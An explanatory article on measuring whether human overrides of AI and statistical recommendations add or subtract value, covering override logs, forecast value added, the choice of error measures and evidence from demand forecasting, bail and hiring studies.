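# Measuring whether human overrides of AI recommendations add or subtract value

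## What counts as an override, and what its value is measured against

In many organisations, an AI system recommends a decision and a person makes the final one. A test rates job applicants and a manager chooses whom to hire. A risk tool scores calls to a child-maltreatment hotline and a screener decides which to pursue. A statistical model forecasts next month's sales and a planner adjusts the forecast. The *recommendation* is the output of the model or algorithm before a person changes it. An *override* is a human decision that replaces, alters or blocks that output, and the *override rate* is the share of recommendations that people override.

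Under this definition, a decision is an override if it differs from the software's recommendation, regardless of how the person reached it. A doctor who agrees with most of the recommendation but changes the dose has overridden it. If the doctor ignores the software and independently reaches the same diagnosis, there is no override.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The rules apply to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Article 14 contains no test of whether overrides improve anything.

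A *correction* is an override that turns a wrong recommendation into a right decision. A *harmful override* is one that produces a worse result than following the recommendation would have. A *missed error* occurs when a person accepts a wrong recommendation. Researchers often use other terms for the two failures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, defines "under-reliance" as rejecting correct advice and "over-reliance" as accepting incorrect advice.

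Overrides can add errors as well as remove them, though the harmful ones are easy to overlook. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, counts the risks that human intervention introduces alongside those that come from the AI. An override's *value added* is the loss the recommendation would have caused minus the loss the final decision caused, so it is positive when the override helped and negative when it did harm.

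### Three comparisons

People who say that "humans and AI work better together" may have any of three comparisons in mind.

1. *Human alone against AI alone.* Which would decide better with the job to itself? Nobody overrides anything on either side of this comparison.
2. *Human with AI against human alone.* Does the tool help the people who use it?
3. *The final decision against the recommendation left untouched.* On the same cases, did the changes people made improve on what the model had already put forward?

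Only the last of these is a measure of overrides. The answers can also differ, as *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) points out in a review of risk tools in criminal courts. A tool may predict better than judges do and still fail to improve their decisions when they receive its predictions as advice, and an accurate recommendation has little effect if judges routinely disregard it.

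Many studies stop at the second comparison. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes work that only checks whether the joint result beats the human alone. That check is sensible before buying a tool, but it can give a misleading picture of overrides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks that show how. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews in one and classified images of birds in the other. The experimental design was the same and the AI was equally accurate in both. The last two columns here are subtractions, in percentage points.

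| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Gain over human alone | Gain over the untouched recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 |

The hotel task showed the larger gain over unaided humans, but nearly all of that gain came from following an AI that was much better than the people. When people departed from its recommendations, they lost accuracy on balance. In the bird task, people were better than the model, and their changes improved accuracy a great deal.

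The same pattern holds across the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, in more than 95% of which a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. People with AI did clearly better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI was stronger alone, by 0.23. This second comparison is with the untouched recommendation only in the experiments where the AI was stronger, and there the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Where people were stronger, the combination beat both. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) cites similar evidence from a 2021 review of 53 articles that reported results for people alone, AI alone and people with AI. People with AI did best in only 16 of them. Because these studies mostly used laboratory tasks, often with crowdworkers or students, their averages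 are a poor guide to any particular workplace, but they are a good reason to measure the effect there.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI help than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. This could happen if the doctors' corrections and harmful overrides roughly cancelled out, so the result does not mean that their changes were worthless.

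An updated version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a study in which 101 physicians each worked through six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they chose. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether the chat interface helped, but not how much value the doctors' overrides added or subtracted. Valuing an override requires knowing which recommendation the doctor saw, and the recommendations varied because each doctor asked the model different things.

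The error can also hide overrides that help. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that showing a judge an algorithm's recommendations in a Wisconsin bail trial did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but that following the recommendations automatically would have done worse than the judge. Someone who measured only whether the tool helped would have found no improvement and missed that the judge's departures from the recommendations added value.

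### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 900 of which are right, and people override 80 of the 1,000. Because there are only two possible answers, an override always either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with a wrong answer. Every case therefore falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the recommendation was right and whether it was overridden.

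| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 855 | 45 (harmful overrides) | 900 |
| Recommendation wrong | 65 (missed errors) | 35 (corrections) | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The final decisions are right in 855 + 35 = 890 cases. Accuracy has fallen from 90.0% to 89.0%. If each wrong decision counts as a loss of one, the recommendations would have caused a loss of 100 and the final decisions caused a loss of 110, so the overrides have a value added of −10. (Real errors rarely cost the same in both directions, and unequal costs can reverse the verdict.)

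The override rate, 8%, reflects none of this. It would be the same if all 80 overrides had been corrections, which would make accuracy 98.0%, or if all 80 had been harmful, which would make it 82.0%. The agreement rate, 92%, is 100% minus the override rate, so it is no more informative. Both figures are still popular. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of their 22 papers reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing its advice, and they note that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) asks organisations to check how often staff reject or amend a model's outputs, but warns that a high rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight and should be considered alongside reviews of individual cases.

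A list of the errors that staff caught would mislead in a different way. It would include the 35 successful overrides but omit the 45 harmful ones, because the people who made those believed they were fixing something.

Comparing people's accuracy with and without the AI also doesn't measure the value of their overrides. Suppose the same staff would have been right 820 times without the AI. The tool has then raised their accuracy from 82% to 89%, but they would have made ten more right decisions if they had accepted every recommendation.

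The people in this example can tell good recommendations from bad ones to some degree. They overrode 35% of the wrong recommendations and only 5% of the right ones, so they were seven times as likely to override when the model was wrong. If they had overridden 80 cases at random, they would have expected about 8 corrections and 72 harmful overrides, and accuracy would have dropped to about 83.6%. The overrides they actually made still lowered accuracy, because right recommendations are much more common than wrong ones.

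It is possible to say exactly how good they would have to be. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the recommendations, $w$ the share of wrong recommendations that people override, and $r$ the share of right ones. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,w - a\,r,$$

which here is 0.1 × 0.35 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.01. It is positive only if $w/r$ exceeds $a/(1-a)$. For a model that is right 90% of the time, people must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the figure is 99. So a team whose overrides used to help can start doing harm without getting any worse at the job, simply because the organisation has installed a better model.

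### Why people override

One account of why people overrule a model is that they have *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the model lacks. A rival account is that they introduce bias and noise through prejudice, fatigue, or reliance on a vivid detail that predicts very little.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express both accounts in one notation. A model's prediction is $f(X)$, a function of recorded characteristics $X$, and a human's is $g(X, U, \varepsilon)$, where $U$ stands for facts about the case that the model did not receive, such as a defendant's expression of remorse, and $\varepsilon$ stands for irrelevant cues. A person who overrides may be responding to $U$, to $\varepsilon$, or to both. They may also weigh the facts in $X$ differently from the model, for better or worse.

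Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) point out in *Discretion in Hiring* that when a manager overrides a job test by hiring someone with a poor score, the firm cannot tell whether the manager had private evidence in the applicant's favour, was biased or was simply mistaken. They studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against it. If managers did so only when they knew something extra, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers. Instead, their hires left sooner, even after allowing for the test scores of the people who had applied. Early departures were a large cost in these jobs, where the median worker stayed 99 days. The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after a green one had declined would appear to have ignored the test.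 Hoffman and colleagues conclude that bias or error lies behind many of the exceptions, but not that managers never had private information.

Evidence for the first account comes from the child-maltreatment hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when it had displayed an incorrect estimate of risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence that the screeners could recognise some of the tool's mistakes, but not by itself that their overrides added value, because, as the worked example shows, people can override wrong recommendations far more often than right ones and still subtract value overall.

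The two accounts are compatible, and each seems to be true of some people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that about 90% of bail judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and about 10% did better. Managers who adjust sales forecasts add value with some kinds of adjustment and subtract it with others. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes college advisers who learn things from talking to students that no algorithm had recorded. It also cites Kentucky judges who were more likely to override a low-risk score when the defendant was Black.

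Both can be true of the same person on consecutive days. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know anything special. If the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 and a planner expects 120, a planner who weights the two equally enters 110. Suppose that on Monday the planner has just heard about a large order, and should have moved most of the way to 120. On Tuesday the planner has only a hunch, and should have left the forecast at 100. The log shows the same change from 100 to 110 on both days. Asking for a reason would help somewhat, though people can usually find a reason for a hunch too. To find out which kind of override is more common, an organisation has to compare outcomes with the recommendations over many days.

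## Recording overrides and calculating the value they add

When a planner types 120 over a forecast of 100, the original number may be lost, and then nobody can compare the two. For forecasts, the minimum record needed to prevent this is small. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, asks for one row per product per week with the statistical forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales. A company with 100 products would collect 5,200 rows a year. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, called these three numbers a "triple" and gathered 66,068 of them from four companies.

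Triples are enough to calculate whether people's changes reduced the error. An organisation needs a fuller log to learn whose changes reduced it, or whether the person making a change was trying to predict sales.

### The log, field by field

| Field | What it holds | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | The product, applicant or patient, and the period | Repeated decisions about one product look like independent evidence |
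| Recommendation | The model's output, frozen before anyone can change it | There is no baseline |
| Model version and settings | The exact model that produced the output | A new model inherits the old one's record |
| What the person saw | The number on the screen, with any explanation, warning or target beside it | An error in the display looks like an error of judgement |
| Final decision | Acceptances as well as changes, with the time | Missed errors disappear |
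| Person | Whoever decided and whoever approved | Good and bad judges of the model average out |
| Stated reason | A fact that someone can check later | A real lead looks the same as a hunch |
| Target quantity | What the number is an estimate of | The person and the evaluator measure different things |
| Outcome and its date | The result, and when it became final | Provisional results mix with settled ones |

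The timing of the decision matters. If the model issues its forecast for March on 1 March and a planner changes it on the 20th, the planner has already seen most of the month's sales. The change will probably help, but rerunning the model that day would have improved the forecast too.

Forecasts that update automatically create another problem, which Joannes Vermorel, chief executive of the supply-chain software company Lokad, raised in a debate Lokad hosted in January 2025. Suppose the planner has changed a forecast from 100 to 120, and a week later the model takes in new data and raises its forecast to 115. The planner may still want 120, or may want to stay 20 above the model, at 135. The log should therefore record each new recommendation and whether the person confirmed the old override or the software carried it forward.

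An override record needs a separate field for what the person saw, because the display can differ from what the model should have produced, as it did at the child-maltreatment hotline.

Often several people change the same number in turn. Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, gives the example of an apple seller whose marketing, sales and operations managers each adjust the forecast before a meeting settles on a final figure. A log with one row per step lets an analyst calculate the value of each person's change separately, whereas one manager's good change may hide another's bad one if the log has only the first and last numbers.

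Organisations neglect the reason for an override more often than any other field in the record. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, surveyed 149 forecasters, and 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. A useful entry makes a claim that can turn out to be false, such as "supermarket promotion from 4 to 10 May, expected to add 20 units", rather than naming a vague cause such as "market conditions".

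### Overrides that leave no trace

Comparing the model's original rating with the final one misses some overrides. The European Union's guidelines on banks' credit models, as set out in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), list three ways human judgement can enter a rating: through the model's qualitative variables, a changed input, or a changed output. Only a changed output is sure to show up in the comparison.

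Suppose a credit analyst thinks the model's grade for a borrower is too harsh. The analyst can change the grade from 6 to 5, which the log records as an override. Or the analyst can raise the borrower's score for quality of management, rerun the model, and accept the 5 it now recommends. The effect on the loan is the same, but the log records the second case as agreement. To detect this, the system has to store the original inputs and the model's original output.

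Changes to a model's settings are harder to spot because they alter many recommendations at once. In one of the companies Fildes and Goodwin visited, forecasters never used data more than three years old in their statistical methods, because "back then the trends were different". Some forecasts used only the last six months of data. Fildes and Goodwin found no evidence that anyone had tested whether limiting the data helped. An organisation can test this by also running the model in the background on its standard settings, and treating the difference between the two sets of forecasts as an override by whoever chose the new settings.

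Software that starts recording when the user opens a recommendation will also miss some overrides, such as when a doctor never opens the recommendation and decides on something different. The system should save a recommendation for every case and record separately whether anyone looked at it. People also sometimes accept a recommendation in the tool and then change the order by phone or in a spreadsheet, so the system should log the final decision from a record of what the organisation did, such as the purchase order. When Fildes and colleagues asked about a version of this problem, the forecasters in their four companies said that senior managers did not change the final forecasts afterwards.

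### Defining the target

The retailer among those four companies illustrates what happens when nobody has written down what a number means. Its four forecasters were responsible for more than 26,000 forecasts a week and adjusted about 8% of them. Fildes and Goodwin measured the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the miss as a percentage of actual sales. For the forecasts that staff raised, the error was 32% before the adjustment and 65% after. Of these upward adjustments, 83% were either too large or in the wrong direction.

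The forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shops should hold so that they would rarely run out, rather than predicting sales. When the system forecast 500 units, they might enter 550, because that would cover all but the most extreme demand. If customers then bought 500, the evaluation counted an error of 50, although the forecasters had intended to have stock left over.

This is only a partial defence. The forecasters called their figures "forecasts", so colleagues could easily have taken them for expected sales. They had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether their changes led to too much stock or too little. They also adjusted the same figures for promotions. So the rise from 32% to 65% is poor evidence of how much harm the adjustments did, and there is no good evidence that they helped either.

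With a written target, a fair test would have been possible. Suppose the forecasters had agreed to enter the level that demand should exceed in only one week out of 20. Someone could then count how often demand did exceed it. There is also a matching way to score each entry. If $q$ is a stock level meant to be sufficient with probability $\tau$, and demand turns out to be $Y$, the loss is

$$\tau\,(Y-q)\ \text{ if } Y \ge q, \qquad (1-\tau)\,(q-Y)\ \text{ if } Y < q.$$

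With $\tau = 0.95$, a unit of shortage counts 19 times as much as a unit left over. But scoring the model's 500 this way would be unfair, because 500 was a forecast of sales. The right baseline is the stock level the model would have recommended for the same risk of running out.

The confusion can also go the other way. In Doherty's example, the operations manager lowers the demand forecast for apples because a sorting machine will be out of service. The new figure is a forecast of how many apples the company can supply, which doesn't affect how many its customers want.

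Telling people what to estimate may not be enough. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, ran an experiment with 368 people, most of whom had forecasting experience. Each saw 30 weeks of sales and forecast demand for the next week. They were told, both in writing and in speech, to give only the most likely demand, because other departments would deal with stock later. Their pay depended on accuracy. Some groups also saw the retailer's service level, its target probability of not running out of stock.

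People who saw a service level of 98.5% forecast too high. For a product with a long shelf life, their forecasts were on average 3.4% above the benchmark in ordinary weeks and 7.2% above it in promotional weeks. Forecasts by people who saw no service level were on average 0.3% and 1.2% below the benchmark. A service level of 85%, which is low for this industry, did not produce over-forecasting overall. *A hidden anchor* (Fahimnia, Arvan and colleagues, 2023) had reported the same anchoring in an earlier experiment with both students and practitioners.

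These biases are far smaller than the retailer's errors, and the sales histories were artificial, though modelled on two real companies. Even so, the biases are large enough to turn a small improvement in accuracy into a small loss. If a team's forecasts are consistently high, an evaluator should check whether the screen showed a stock target. Fildes and Goodwin advise estimating the most likely demand first, then adjusting separately for the relative costs of having too much and too little stock. The log would then contain two numbers, each with its own test.

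### A legal duty to check

Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation applies to banks that use their own rating models to work out how much capital they need. These banks must document when human judgement may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process, and who is responsible for each override. They must also analyse how the loans with overridden ratings perform, including those overridden "by a particular person". Article 14 of the AI Act contains no equivalent requirement.

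Article 172(3) doesn't specify what to compare the performance with. The bank that wrote to the EBA described one possibility, which is to compare the actual default rate with the rates implied by the grades before and after the override. Say the model puts a group of borrowers in a grade with an expected default rate of 4%, analysts move them to a grade with 1%, and 2% default. The analysts were right that the model was too pessimistic, and their figure was closer to the actual rate. But they overcorrected, so a bank that relied on the new grades would underestimate its risk.

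Doing this for each analyst is difficult because defaults are rare. An analyst who has overridden 50 ratings in such a group should expect one default if the true rate is 2% and two if it is 4%. Seeing no defaults among the 50 borrowers proves little, since it would happen 36% of the time at a 2% rate and 13% of the time at a 4% rate.

The bank mainly asked what to do with old overrides when the model changes. It argued that analysts had made them in response to the old model's inputs and weights, so carrying them over to a new model would make no sense, especially if the new model already included the information that prompted them. The EBA replied that banks should generally still take overrides into account. Where the old ratings are missing or no longer suitable, a bank should make what adjustment it can and add a margin for the uncertainty. Outside banking, the same difficulty is a reason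 to start a new tally of value added whenever the model changes and keep the old one for comparison.

### Forecast value added

Companies that forecast demand have a name for the calculation. Gilliland defines *forecast value added* as the change in a measure of forecasting performance that one can attribute to a particular step or participant in the process. For an override, the step is the move from the recommendation to the final forecast. If $R_i$ is the recommendation in case $i$, $F_i$ the final forecast and $Y_i$ the outcome, then with absolute error as the loss, the value added is

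$$v_i = |Y_i - R_i| - |Y_i - F_i|.$$

An adjustment can therefore never add or subtract more than its own size. An adjustment away from the outcome subtracts exactly its own size, while one towards the outcome helps as long as it is less than twice as large as needed.

Gilliland recommends adding a further baseline, the no-change forecast, which assumes that the next period's sales will equal the last period's. In his example, the average percentage error is 50% for the no-change forecast, 40% for the statistical forecast and 42% after management overrides. The model reduced the error by 10 percentage points and the overrides increased it by 2. If the no-change forecast had an error of 40% and the model 50%, the managers' 42% would be an improvement of 8 points on the model, but the company would have done better to use the no-change forecast alone. For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent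 baseline is a rule that gives every case the more common answer.

A no-change forecast may do best in this comparison and still be a bad one to use. Gilliland imagines sales of 1,000 units in the last week of one year and 100 in the first week of the next. A supply chain that followed the no-change forecast would gear up for 1,000 a week and then immediately cut back to 100. A moving average would be steadier and almost as easy to produce.

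Dividing the total by the number of overrides gives the average value of an override. Dividing it by the number of recommendations, including those that nobody changed, gives the effect on the whole operation, which equals the override rate multiplied by the average value of an override. Suppose one team overrides 8% of its forecasts and reduces the error by 10 units each time, while another overrides 91% and reduces it by 1 unit each time. The first team looks much better per override, but the second is slightly ahead per forecast, by 0.91 units to 0.80, so a report that gives only one average can favor either team. The second team also made more than 11 times as many changes, and it might lose very little by dropping most of them.

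### Five overrides and several verdicts

The five overrides below show how much the result depends on the choice of error measure. The last is Fildes and Goodwin's example of a wrong-direction adjustment.

| Recommendation | Final forecast | Outcome | Error of recommendation | Error of final forecast | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 130 | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| 100 | 140 | 105 | 5 | 35 | −30 |
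| 200 | 150 | 160 | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| 80 | 84 | 83 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 600 | 650 | 580 | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| | | **Total** | **98** | **126** | **−28** |

Three of the five overrides helped, yet the total error rose by 28 units, or 5.6 per override. The overrides in the second and fifth rows increased the error for different reasons. In the second, the planner was right that sales would exceed 100, but raised the forecast by 40 when an increase of 5 was needed. In the fifth, the forecast was already too high and the planner raised it further.

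Other ways to summarise the same five rows give other answers.

| Measure | Recommendations | Final forecasts | Effect of the overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total absolute error | 98 | 126 | Worse by 28 |
| Sum of squared errors | 2,934 | 6,326 | More than doubled |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 12.0% | 12.1% | Almost none |
| Median absolute error | 20 | 10 | Halved |
| Median value added | – | – | Better by 2 |

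The arithmetic is all correct, but the measures weight misses differently. Squared error gives the most weight to large misses, so the 70-unit miss in the last row accounts for most of the final total. The median doesn't depend on how bad the worst cases are. If the last override had missed by 700 units, the median value added would still be +2. The percentage error hardly changes because it divides each miss by the size of the sale. The harmful override on the biggest seller increased the error by 50 units but only 8.6 percentage points, while the third override reduced it by 30 units and nearly 19 points.

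Conflicts like this also occur in real data. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, examined 6,882 monthly forecasts from a maker of household and personal care products, whose staff had adjusted 4,779 of them. The adjustments reduced the median percentage error but increased the mean percentage error, which was calculated after removing the most extreme values.

Davydenko and Fildes trace much of the trouble with percentage errors to dividing by actual sales. When sales are very low, an ordinary error becomes a very large percentage, and when they are zero, the calculation is impossible. Percentage errors also favour low forecasts. If sales are 100, a forecast can be 300% too high but at most 100% too low. The measure may therefore make upward overrides look worse than downward ones.

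As an alternative, they propose comparing the two forecasts within each product. This method divides the average absolute error of the final forecasts by that of the recommendations for each product, then takes a weighted geometric mean of these ratios, so that halving the error on one product and doubling it on another cancel out. By this measure, the company's adjustments helped on average. The measure suits organisations that care about proportional improvement across many products of different sizes. If the five rows above were five separate products with equal weights, the average ratio would be 0.93, a 7% improvement, even though the total error in units rose by 29%, which would matter to a warehouse manager who has to store the surplus.

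An organisation should choose its measure based on the consequences of a miss, and do so before it sees the results. Otherwise people can pick whichever measure supports their position, quoting the median to keep the overrides or the total to stop them.

### Why the number of overrides exaggerates the evidence

Five cases are too few to show whether overrides add or subtract value. Without the last row, the total would change from a loss to an improvement of 22. The values vary so much that it would take about 145 independent overrides with the same average and spread for the average loss to reach twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for ruling out chance.

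But overrides are seldom independent. Doherty quotes research in which forecasters tended to follow one adjustment with another in the same direction. A planner who believes all spring that a product's sales are about to surge may raise its forecast 12 times, and those 12 overrides are closer to one opinion than to 12. If the first two rows of the small table are the same product in successive months, the table covers only four products, with average values of −5, +30, +2 and −50. The median then changes from a gain of 2 to a loss of 1.5.

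Analysts usually treat all the overrides of one product, or by one person, as a cluster. To find the margin of error, they can repeatedly draw whole clusters at random and recalculate the result each time. If the same few planners handle all the products, analysts should do this once by planner and once by product, and use the wider margin. With only three planners, there may be no reliable margin, even if the log contains many thousands of rows.

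Averages by product are also worth reporting. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of products. Gilliland describes how analysts at the manufacturer Newell Rubbermaid plotted the spread of value added across products, because an average loss of 2 percentage points from overrides could hide much larger losses on many products and gains on others.

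### Why untouched cases are the wrong comparison

In the five-case example, the final forecasts missed by 25.2 units on average, and the original recommendations would have missed by 19.6, so the overrides added an average of 5.6 units of error. Comparing the error on overridden cases with the error on the rest can overstate this harm. If the forecasts that nobody overrode missed by 10 units on average, overrides would appear to have added about 15 units of error each, because that comparison ignores how far off the recommendations in the five cases already were.

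Planners override the model for promotions, new products and strikes, when it is likely to do badly. This can make good overrides look harmful when they are compared with the forecasts planners left unchanged. If the model would have missed by 30 units in promotional weeks and planners cut that to 15, their error is still larger than the model's 10-unit error in quiet weeks. Harmful overrides can also look good, when people override easy cases and leave the hard ones alone.

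The solution is to compare the recommendation and the final decision on the same case, as the formula for $v_i$ does. This is usually possible for demand forecasts because both numbers can be checked against sales. But if a low forecast leads to empty shelves, recorded sales will be lower than demand, and the forecast will look more accurate than it was. The log should therefore record when a product was out of stock.

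### Is accuracy worth anything?

Doherty, head of communication at Lokad, objects to measuring forecast value added at all. Lokad sells software that optimises supply-chain decisions, so it competes with the practice of having people adjust forecasts by hand. His main complaint is that forecast value added measures accuracy, while a company wants profit. Improving accuracy in one department may cost more than it brings in, and another department's mistakes may have no noticeable effect.

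Vermorel gave two examples in the Lokad debate. If a supplier has a minimum order, a good forecast and a poor one may lead to the same purchase. And for products that seldom sell, the most accurate forecast is often zero. If a spare part sells one unit in one week out of four, a forecast of zero misses by an average of 0.25 units a week, and a forecast of one misses by 0.75. A planner who overrides zero with one has a value added of −0.5 units a week, but a shop that always followed the model would never stock the part.

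The same point applies to the five overrides above. Suppose the company orders exactly what it forecasts. The recommendations would have left it 38 units short and 60 units over, and the final forecasts left it 20 short and 106 over. If a unit short and a unit over each cost £1, the overrides lost £28. If a unit short costs £3 because the customer goes elsewhere, the recommendations would have cost £174 and the final forecasts cost £166, so the overrides added £8. The overrides add value only if a unit short costs more than about 2.6 times as much as a unit over.

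The forecasting journal Foresight published five commentaries alongside Doherty's article, including *FVA Remains Relevant and Valuable*. One commentator, Jeff Baker, who teaches supply-chain management at MIT, also argued against Vermorel in the debate. Baker cited a survey of eight consumer goods companies in which a 1% reduction in forecast error was worth, per $1 billion of revenue, about $1.7 million from less over-forecasting and about $1 million from less under-forecasting. He also argued that nobody can trace a company's profit to a single forecast, because purchasing, manufacturing and transport decisions come in between. It is therefore reasonable to hold forecasters responsible for accuracy, but not for those other decisions.

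Eight companies is a small sample, and an average saving across them doesn't mean that every improvement in forecast accuracy saves money. Two later studies simulated stock control with retail sales data. Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023), in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, found that better accuracy generally lowered inventory costs, but that better rules for ordering stock could lower them more. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, found that accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost at least as much as losing sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best, especially for products that sell irregularly.

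Doherty is right that accuracy is an unreliable stand-in for money. This is a reason to change the loss in the formula, which the formula allows. A company that knows its ordering rules can use the same log to work out what it would have ordered under the recommendation and under the final forecast, then compare the costs. If the costs are too uncertain, it can try a few plausible cost ratios and see whether the sign of the value added changes.

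The calculation should also include review time. In a passage that Doherty quotes, Gilliland asks whether an analyst who reduces the error by one percentage point is worth the expense of reviewing every forecast. *20 Years of FVA* (Gilliland, 2023) describes the method's purpose as finding waste, so that a company can keep the same accuracy with less work. An override step that adds zero value fails by that standard, because the company pays for it without gaining accuracy.

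Doherty's second objection is that the method can't separate insight from luck. A marketing manager may raise the apple forecast because of a new slogan, and sales may then rise because of the weather. This is true of a single override, but it is much less of a problem over hundreds of them. Random changes to a reasonable forecast make it worse on average, so a team that keeps reducing the error is unlikely to be doing so by chance. However, if the model is always 5% too low, a planner who adds 5% to everything will have a positive value added without knowing anything about any particular product. The company could get the same benefit by correcting the model, so it needs a separate test of whether overrides add information beyond that correction. Recording checkable reasons also helps, since someone can look up whether a promotion took place and how much it sold.

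Doherty also warns that departments will manipulate the measure once managers judge them by it, for instance by making needless changes to appear useful. The danger depends on what managers reward. If they set a target for the share of overrides that help, they encourage tiny, safe changes like the one from 80 to 84, which counts as much as the one that saved 30 units. Gilliland reports that salespeople at the mattress company Tempur-Pedic made fewer frivolous changes after the company stopped requiring them to adjust every forecast and instead challenged them to beat the computer.

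His remaining complaint is that a single number ignores uncertainty. Baker replied that forecasters can publish a range along with the number, and that Stefan de Kok, another forecasting specialist, has worked out a version of value added for forecasts that give probabilities. De Kok also criticizes the standard method. *A Critical Review of Forecast Value Added* (de Kok, 2023) proposes changes to the formula, the error measure and the way analysts separate different kinds of error.

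Vermorel would rather have salespeople report what they know to a specialist, who builds it into the model as an input. The specialist can test this input on past data without waiting months for new outcomes, but only if similar events have happened before. The process also still relies on human judgement. The salesperson's estimate of a promotion's size now enters before the model runs, so a log of changed outputs won't record it.

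## What happened when managers adjusted statistical forecasts

Demand forecasting offers the best evidence on overrides, because companies make thousands of forecasts and can soon compare them with actual sales. The most detailed record comes from four British-based companies and contains 66,068 cases, each with a statistical forecast, a final forecast and the actual outcome. Fildes and colleagues first reported the results in a 2006 working paper, then published them as *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009).

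All four companies followed much the same routine. At the start of each period, software produced a forecast for every product from its past sales. It used either exponential smoothing, which gives recent sales more weight than older ones, or Focus forecasting, which uses whichever of several simple rules has worked best lately. Forecasting, marketing, production and sales staff then met to review the forecasts. They looked at promotional plans, weather forecasts, stock levels and news about customers, and agreed on final figures. The pharmaceutical company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours.

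| Company | Forecasts | Products | Share adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals (monthly) | 5,165 | 213 | 63% |
| Food (monthly) | 2,360 | 296 | 92% |
| Household products (monthly) | 2,803 | 244 | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group (weekly) | 12,400 | 191 | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group (weekly) | 43,340 | 592 | 8% |

Fildes and Goodwin report that the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts on average, which is close to the figure for the three manufacturers. The share across all forecasts combined was 19%, because the retailer supplied most of them and adjusted few.

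The study covers only forecasts for the next month or week. It leaves out cases where sales or the software's forecast were below 10 units, so the results may not apply to products that sell only occasionally. The results below are for the manufacturers only, because the retailer's staff were often estimating how much stock to hold.

### Raising and lowering the forecast

| Manufacturers | Upward adjustments | Downward adjustments |
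|---|---|---|
| Number | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Mean percentage error, before and after | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
| Median percentage error, before and after | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Right direction, too small | 34% | 47% |
| Right direction, too large | 32% | 25% |
| Wrong direction | 34% | 28% |

Downward adjustments improved both the mean and the median error. Upward adjustments improved the median but made the mean much worse, even after the researchers removed the most extreme 2% of values. Most of the harm came from the third of upward adjustments that went in the wrong direction, which added 44 percentage points of error on average. Upward adjustments that went in the right direction added 8 points on average when they went too far and removed 16 when they didn't go far enough.

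The managers picked the right group of forecasts to raise, but they raised them about twice as far as they should have. Those forecasts had been too low by a median of 9.8%, and after the adjustment they were typically 9.4% too high. The forecasts they lowered went from 14.0% too high to 2.2% too low, which is close to ideal.

Fildes and colleagues tested whether timing errors could explain wrong-direction adjustments. A planner might, for example, correctly expect a promotion to lift sales but expect the lift in March when it comes in April. If timing were the problem, few of the adjustments made in the month after a wrong-direction one should also have been in the wrong direction. But 33% were, about the same as the overall rate, and for upward adjustments the figure was 43%.

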